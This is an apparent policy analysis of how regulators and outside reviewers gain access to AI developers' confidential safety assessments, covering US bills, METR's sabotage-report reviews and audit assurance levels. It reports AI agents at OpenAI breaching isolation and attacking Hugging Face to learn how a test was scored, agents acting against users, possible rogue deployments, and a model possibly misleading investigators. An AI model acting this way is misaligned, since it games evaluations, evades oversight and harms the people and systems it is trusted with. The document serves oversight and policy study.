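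According to PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary of the bill's July text, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to use a licensed verifier at least every six months and give it timely access to unredacted material. The developer would have 14 days to respond to the assessment, the verifier would give its opinion within another 7 days, and a report would reach the Under Secretary within 30 days. A larger group of developers would need annual audits and would have to publish a redacted audit report. The bill would exempt the assessment reports and supporting material held by the Under Secretary from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal law that lets anyone request government records.

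"Unredacted" probably does not include privileged legal advice, because a general duty to share material with a private verifier may not be explicit enough to override the privilege. The final text should say whether developers can withhold legal advice, since showing it to an independent verifier could waive the privilege.

The bill would give private verifiers better access than the government. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis published by the Canary Institute, notes that the July text grants no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. The Under Secretary would receive incident reports but could not compel a developer to answer follow-up questions. The analysis compares this unfavourably with aviation, where one body collects confidential reports and another investigates crashes with subpoena power. It also cites the Cyber Safety Review Board as a warning from cybersecurity.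 The board, which had no subpoena power and no basis in statute, investigated an intrusion into Microsoft's email service in 2024. The government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating another breach.

Supporters see the verifiers as the bill's main strength. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law, and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves poor. Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, liked that the bill covers only a handful of companies and spares start-ups (quoted in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

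Fathom nevertheless wanted the government to be able to make companies fix problems early. The July text let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, so a verifier might document a serious weakness for months before anyone could act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, similarly warns in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers in general can't change what companies do unless other tools back them up.

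Much would also depend on rules that nobody has written yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists what the Under Secretary would have to settle, including verifiers' conflicts of interest, the minimum content of an assessment, and when a verifier would lose its licence. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the July text gave the office no money.

The July text would also have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, had objected to similar wording in an earlier draft. His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of its effect on state law. Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal rules do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries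 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not signed on to it.

### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three proposals, partly because it would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

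SAFE AI is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Jacobs argued that no industry should police itself, and Maloy said that companies should be able to show they had done the necessary work before wide release, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

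An evaluator who works inside a company can notice things that a regulator requesting documents wouldn't know to ask about, such as a test that staff abandoned halfway. A government evaluator also doesn't depend on the developer for repeat business. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's own proposals for regulation, suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from nothing, since there are only about five leading developers. But it warns that mandatory testing will be limited by the federal testing centre's capacity. A centre with too few staff would have to choose between delaying releases and skimping on tests.

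### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

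The department could block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

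The most serious objection is that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and that the department could never set standards for them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, cites Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. That seems likely, since the developer would be the customer and every evaluator's certificate would have the same legal effect. Hashim also objects that the court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer.

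Anthropic defended the draft as a set of sensible policies it had advocated openly since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim thinks the draft is better than FRONTIER on companies' security and on models that escape containment. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the company was challenging the label in court. A developer in that position could reasonably want a judge involved, for fear that officials would use a safety power to punish it. But judicial review of government orders doesn't require weak auditors, so this fear can't justify the self-certification.

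Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that went further. He proposed that government agencies or licensed third parties run mandatory tests, and that states remain free to set stricter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he also wanted evaluators inside companies to have "employee-like access". A statute would need to define that phrase carefully, since some employees see legal advice that a developer could not safely show to an outside evaluator.

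### The voluntary federal framework

The federal government already tests AI models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, examine new models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

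On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered several agencies to design a broader voluntary framework. A developer may submit a model, and the agencies use a classified test of its hacking ability to decide whether the framework covers it. If so, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

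The order rules out mandatory licensing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford still think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect make the administration's current approach official, which suggests that developers don't feel entirely free to refuse. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies in dispute with the administration.

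A developer that includes legal advice in its submission could lose privilege over that advice, because courts might see the disclosure as voluntary even if the developer felt pressed to join. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information preserves privilege, but only for material such as technical signs of an attack and methods of defence, so it probably wouldn't cover a whole safety assessment.

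In September six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed a one-page White House accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called the approach "self-policing". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by January 31, 2027. Since the accord is voluntary, each auditor's access will presumably depend on its contract.

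### The dispute over the government's records

The government won't release the voluntary framework, so outsiders don't know what developers are expected to do under it. In August 2026 Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested the text under FOIA, along with the names of the trusted partners and records of the framework's legal basis, and later sued. The government refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

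Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's answer of October 30. Officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all. The index they sent lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and a draft executive order. The other 28 records are emails and a letter telling AI developers which partners could have early access to a model.

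The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, and the messages about partners partly because they drew on developers' confidential customer lists. It withheld the draft order under an exemption that covers presidential communications, internal deliberations and attorney-client privilege.

Secrecy is plausibly justified for some of this material. A customer list can be a trade secret, and details of the classified test might help a developer or a foreign government game it. It is much harder to see why all seven pages of the framework must stay secret, including any passages on how a company joins and what it must provide. A court could order the government to release such passages if they can be separated from the sensitive ones. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the question.

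The testing centre's independence is also in doubt. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Such coordination could be innocent, especially on national security. But a developer might fear that its test results would reach political staff, and the public might suspect that the White House had influenced a favourable result. Both worries also apply to the SAFE AI Act, which would rely on the government's own evaluators.

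### Does government access inform the public?

The public rarely learns much from what governments are allowed to see. The EU's AI Office can receive an almost unredacted report while everyone else gets a summary. EU citizens can request the Commission's documents, but it normally has to refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In the United States, the Supreme Court made it easier in 2019 for agencies to withhold business information. The information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The owner doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause substantial harm. A developer's test results will often meet that standard.

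Secret reporting is easier to defend under the European law than under the Californian one. Frank reporting may require secrecy, and a regulator that can order changes to a model can use a secret report to protect people who never see it. The Commission could order Larkfield to repair its model without publishing the logs of the twelfth series. California's emergency office has no such power over models. If Larkfield sent it an alarming summary, the office could pass the summary to other parts of government, but nobody would have to act and the public might never learn of it.

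A few laws and bills require some information to be published. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information on safety incidents. The report could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but it won't let anyone check a particular developer's claims. The redacted audit reports under the July version of FRONTIER would be more useful for checking those claims, because each would concern a named company.

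| Law or proposal | Who could look | What they could see | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission and its experts | Documents, the model, source code | Documents on request; tests if these are insufficient or to investigate systemic risk | In force |
| California SB 53 | Emergency services office | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | After an incident; usually every three months | In force |
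| New York RAISE Act | Office in the financial services department | Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Evidence of compliance | Yearly | Audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private verifier | Unredacted safety material | At least every six months | Bill, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifier | Models awaiting approval | Before release | Bill |
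| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Models under test | Before internal use or release | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluator | The developer's practices and models | Periodically | Under revision |
| US voluntary framework | Federal agencies | Models that pass a classified threshold | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | In use; text secret |

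## What have outside reviewers been shown so far?

AI developers invited the most detailed outside reviews of their safety work and negotiated the terms, though no law required the reviews. METR, a non-profit evaluator, did much of the reviewing. It usually publishes its terms alongside its findings, so outsiders can see what it received, how long it had and what the developer could remove. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, Wijk and colleagues followed METR's standard policy of refusing payment from the developer but accepting free use of its models.

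A year earlier, OpenAI had offered METR much narrower terms. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI trained it further to learn how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

### Anthropic's sabotage reports

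METR saw far more of Anthropic's first sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that these models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on harmful goals of their own. It considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model corrupting its successors' training data. METR received the unredacted draft on August 20, 2025, and reviewed a final version dated October 26, so it had about nine weeks.

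METR began by sending Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its own assessment would rely on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Developers check that reasoning for signs of bad intent, which a model trained this way might learn to leave out. Anthropic first said that any such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have prompted that correction if it had only been allowed to read the finished report.

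METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen the completed checklist. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had completed only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is weak support for a company's account of how it trained a model.

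The withheld computing estimates for Opus 4 were even harder to check. Anthropic explained part of the method behind them, but METR could not verify the figures, so the public had to trust METR, which was itself relying on Anthropic.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed some of them. Anthropic could check METR's text for confidential information under a nondisclosure agreement, but Anthropic made no changes.

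When METR published the review, it distinguished its critique of Anthropic's case from a full independent assessment, in which an outsider would gather its own evidence and decide which dangers to examine. METR also acknowledged that it had taken many answers on trust and that its methods would not work against a developer determined to game the review. Its agreement therefore shows that Anthropic's argument was reasonable, provided the company answered honestly.

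The next sabotage report concerned Claude Opus 4.6, and METR had less time to review it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a draft on February 11 and received METR's first review two weeks later. Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3, and METR submitted its updated review the next day.

The five passages Anthropic redacted from the public version had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR's private correspondence with Anthropic affected individual findings more. For example, Anthropic had run an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those. This and other details led METR to downgrade a significant concern to a minor one. In another exchange, Anthropic disclosed flaws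 in one of its experiments, which made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes elsewhere in the report.

Anthropic never put this information in its public report, so there was no redaction to show readers that something was missing. A count of redactions can therefore understate how much a reviewer knows that the public doesn't. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the information.

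METR could have made one of its sharpest criticisms without seeing any confidential material. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace a junior researcher. In the final results, none of them thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. But Anthropic's system card says that three had first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their minds after the company followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

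METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to report before release won't have that evidence.

Anthropic could also veto publication of this review, a power that METR wants to remove from future agreements. Anthropic did not use the veto, and the only redaction was a minor point that METR reworded to reveal less about how the model was trained. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, which was a useful safeguard because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

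By May 2026 METR had reviewed the part of Anthropic's first full risk report that dealt with automated research. It published two versions of its review, one on the report as it stood on April 27 and one that took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR promised to update its review again if the corrected report differed in ways that mattered. The assessment covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR pointed out that it therefore did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

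### Four developers at once

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally, rather than reviewing a document that one of them had written. METR had access to the companies' internal models, including the raw reasoning the models wrote before answering. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI, and how fast their research was moving. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026.

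METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. According to The Decoder, the report also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

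This was closer to an independent case than the sabotage reviews were, because METR chose the question and ran its own tests. But the evidence was uneven, because METR also had results from a separate exercise inside Anthropic, in which testers acted as attackers, and nothing similar from the other three developers.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

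The companies could not block the report, but they affected what readers learned. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledges was subjective. METR says the companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" without any note in the text. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

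As a result, the public learned something about the industry but not which of the four companies had the weakest defences. The companies are rivals and might well have refused to take part on any other terms. Their right to withdraw silently is harder to accept, because readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined, disliked what METR found, and left.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

On July 29, 2026, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total.

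The agreement limited the reviewers to seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents received, what they did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they hid their actions. METR had already proposed similar versions of six of them in a public post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking contributed to their behaviour.

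OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from the final week. The agreement left out three topics from METR's earlier post: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

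Within those limits, OpenAI gave the reviewers a lot of material. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

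The investigators had two sets of records, so they could test whether OpenAI had left much out. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded from this that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. METR had no comparable check in its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports.

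They found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The extra visits improved the report considerably. Until the third visit, the investigators thought a word the agents often used referred to a stage of a project, when it was an agent's name. Cotra said they learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If OpenAI had limited them to two days, part of the report would probably have been wrong.

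Six days was too short for three people to read the evidence, especially as they could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It made errors that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

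The investigators had no access to the model that had supplied the other 95 per cent. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators could read what the model had done but couldn't run it again under different conditions. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further data.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI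 removed nothing important to their conclusions.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgement calls on drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot know what the report would have looked like without that concern.

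### Was the inquiry too narrow?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the newspaper that the inquiry had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, and that breach continued after July 13. He thought that breach probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. One of the three investigators came from Redwood, so he had little reason to belittle their work.

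Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. The Indian Express reports her argument that if outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect, they can examine AI. This is a good answer to the claim that commercial secrecy rules out inspection, but it is less helpful for deciding what a voluntary reviewer should do when a company offers limited access and no law requires more.

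OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use the lessons to support future investigations. Wijk and colleagues called OpenAI's release of the transcripts and its help in arranging interviews "an excellent precedent". OpenAI published its own 38-page report, which covered the whole two months in less depth. The investigators did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

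The inquiry was clearly worth doing. It gave the public a far more detailed account of the attack, and OpenAI twice widened access when the investigators asked for more. But Shlegeris is right about the scope. OpenAI chose the period to be examined and excluded its own conduct, so a regulator cannot learn from the report whether the company responded well. If other developers copy these terms, a company under investigation will usually decide which part of an incident outsiders examine.

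### Reviewers working inside OpenAI

A separate exercise at OpenAI gave outsiders deeper access, but the public learned less from it. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher from July 21 to August 11 to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the two could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and gave them devices that stayed in the building.

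The reviewers found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. Some secrecy was reasonable because the full report described ways around a security system, but that does not explain why the reviewers couldn't say that something had been redacted, as METR had done in its reviews of Anthropic's reports.

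OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar promise. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because OpenAI offers only some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

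Under terms Apollo has published, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether the company's models could secretly work against it and whether its safeguards would detect this. The team will have access to unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and staff, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

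Apollo accepted a tighter limit on publishing what employees tell it. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that managers ignored a warning, and no document recorded this, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

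| Engagement | Main material | Time | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 review | Unredacted report, sample data, staff answers | About nine weeks | Check for confidential information |
| Claude Opus 4.6 review | Unredacted report, written answers | About three weeks | Redactions and a full veto |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | Four companies' internal models and non-public information | Four-week assessment period | Redactions; silent withdrawal |
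| OpenAI incident inquiry | About 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | Six days on site | Redactions |
| OpenAI monitoring review | Internal code, documents, some staff | Three weeks | Broad summary only, with redactions the reviewers couldn't disclose |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Models, training data, monitoring systems, staff | Four months | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

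### When Anthropic must have a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also includes outside review. The company says it is working towards regular public reviews of its risk reports, but it treats them as an experiment and requires them in only two situations.

In the first, a risk report must cover a "highly capable" model and be "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed a threshold for automated AI research. That happens if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also happens if AI progress is running at double its normal pace, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. A report is significantly redacted if the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that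 readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the report's conclusions. The chief executive, the designated safety officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this description.

The trust, whose trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors, can also demand a review of all or part of any risk report, for any reason. Version 3.2 of the policy gave it this power on April 29, 2026, along with the right to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Reviews it requests may be public or private.

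The first condition leaves out some important cases. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not trigger a review unless it had also crossed the research threshold, however much Anthropic cut from the report. Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of that threshold, by Anthropic's own determination, so METR's reviews in the spring of 2026 were probably voluntary. The test also depends on redactions, so it misses subjects left out entirely, as when Anthropic failed to mention its contractors' unfiltered traffic in February. The trust could still ask for a review in such cases, but it would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

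The rules on choosing reviewers are stricter. Anthropic looks for experience in testing dangerous abilities and in recognising misleading test results. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also cannot have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. METR takes no fees for these reviews, so it easily meets the financial requirement. But it needs good relationships with developers, which fits less well with the policy's rule against reviewers who depend entirely on working with such companies.

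Reviewers should receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, with almost nothing redacted apart from the narrow exception for Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers by expertise, as long as at least one reviewer gets each section. It will ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and safety officer will already have approved the report by then, so a critical review may come too late to affect a release. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

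Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They are to comment on the evidence, the reasoning and any disagreements, and on whether the redactions were justified and important. METR had much weaker rights in March, when Anthropic could have blocked its review altogether. But the policy promises reviewers only the report and some answers to follow-up questions. They have no right to see transcripts or interview employees, even though METR's questions uncovered an error in 2025.

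Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover whether Anthropic's judgements about risk were correct.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's published frameworks have left more to the companies' discretion. OpenAI said in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* that it would have third parties test a model's dangerous abilities if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing and if such testing was available and feasible. Its internal safety group could also ask for independent expert opinions. The framework did not require OpenAI to show outsiders an unredacted risk assessment or let them publish a review of it. The November agreements are more specific, but they are contracts for particular projects.

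In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with government authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of ability and posed an unaddressed material risk to public safety. It said it might also inform other outside organisations. Google went further in practice by joining the *Frontier Risk Report*, but under an agreement with METR that let it withdraw.

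The EU's Code of Practice, which all three companies have signed, commits them more firmly to outside testing than either framework does, including for models that Anthropic's own review rule would not cover. But an evaluator can test a model without reading the developer's assessment of it, so the Code does not guarantee the kind of review METR carried out at Anthropic.

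## How could outsiders check a confidential assessment without publishing it?

Each developer has negotiated its own terms with reviewers, so readers must judge separately how much each review proves. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a common scale. The paper's definition of an audit includes both checking a developer's claims and judging its practices. An audit requires "deep, secure access to non-public information", so testing a public chatbot does not count. Work by a company's own audit department does not count either.

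### Four levels of assurance

The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; statements from the company | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
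| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; unredacted safety cases; samples of logs; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
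| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computing hardware; surprise inspections; several independent audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says. It would probably miss Larkfield's twelfth series of trials unless its own tests happened to produce the same behaviour. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on its own evidence and also checks that customers are using the model it examined. It can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it still assumes that its samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. AAL-4 uses the standard of arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

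The higher levels also guard against what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole company from a correct finding about one part. For example, a developer may protect its main product well but not an internal tool with wider permissions. An auditor who looked only at the public version of Claude would have missed Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic.

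Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. A developer with billions in revenue can afford any of these. Staff are scarcer than money, since the specialised evaluators and government institutes probably employed only a few hundred people on frontier AI when the paper appeared in January 2026.

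### Why the top two levels are not ready

In January the paper described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. Its guess was that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

The main obstacle at these levels is that an auditor has to show that the company has left out nothing important, and even a small act can have large consequences. For example, an employee could switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) out of the building on a USB stick. Auditors hope to use compute accounting, which means matching the work a company's chips have done against the projects it has declared. This might reveal a large secret training run, but it would not reveal that someone had taken the weights, so the paper also suggests paying bounties to whistleblowers.

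Audit conclusions also go out of date, because a developer may change a model's instructions, filters or tools within days. At AAL-3, the certificate should lapse automatically when a change is important enough, but auditors have not yet agreed which changes qualify. Finally, the records that would best prove a company's honesty are often the ones most worth stealing, and the technology for checking them without revealing them is immature.

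### Producing facts and analysing evidence

Buck Shlegeris argues in a post on the forum LessWrong that writers on AI auditing conflate two jobs, and he names *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example. One job is to produce facts, for instance by testing whether a model can write working attack code or by trying to break into the company's network. The other is analysis, or judging what the available facts imply about risk. METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports were mostly analysis.

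Testing a company's network and writing the overall assessment may require different people. Shlegeris sees little benefit in having one organisation do both. He also suspects that, when AI is at its most dangerous, outsiders will produce only a small share of the relevant facts and the company will report the rest. If so, an analyst can reason correctly and still be wrong because the company supplied incomplete facts.

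Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole conclusion. This answers part of the objection, because the lead auditor can ask the specialists how hard they tried and what they were not allowed to see, but it doesn't make the information the company provides any more complete.

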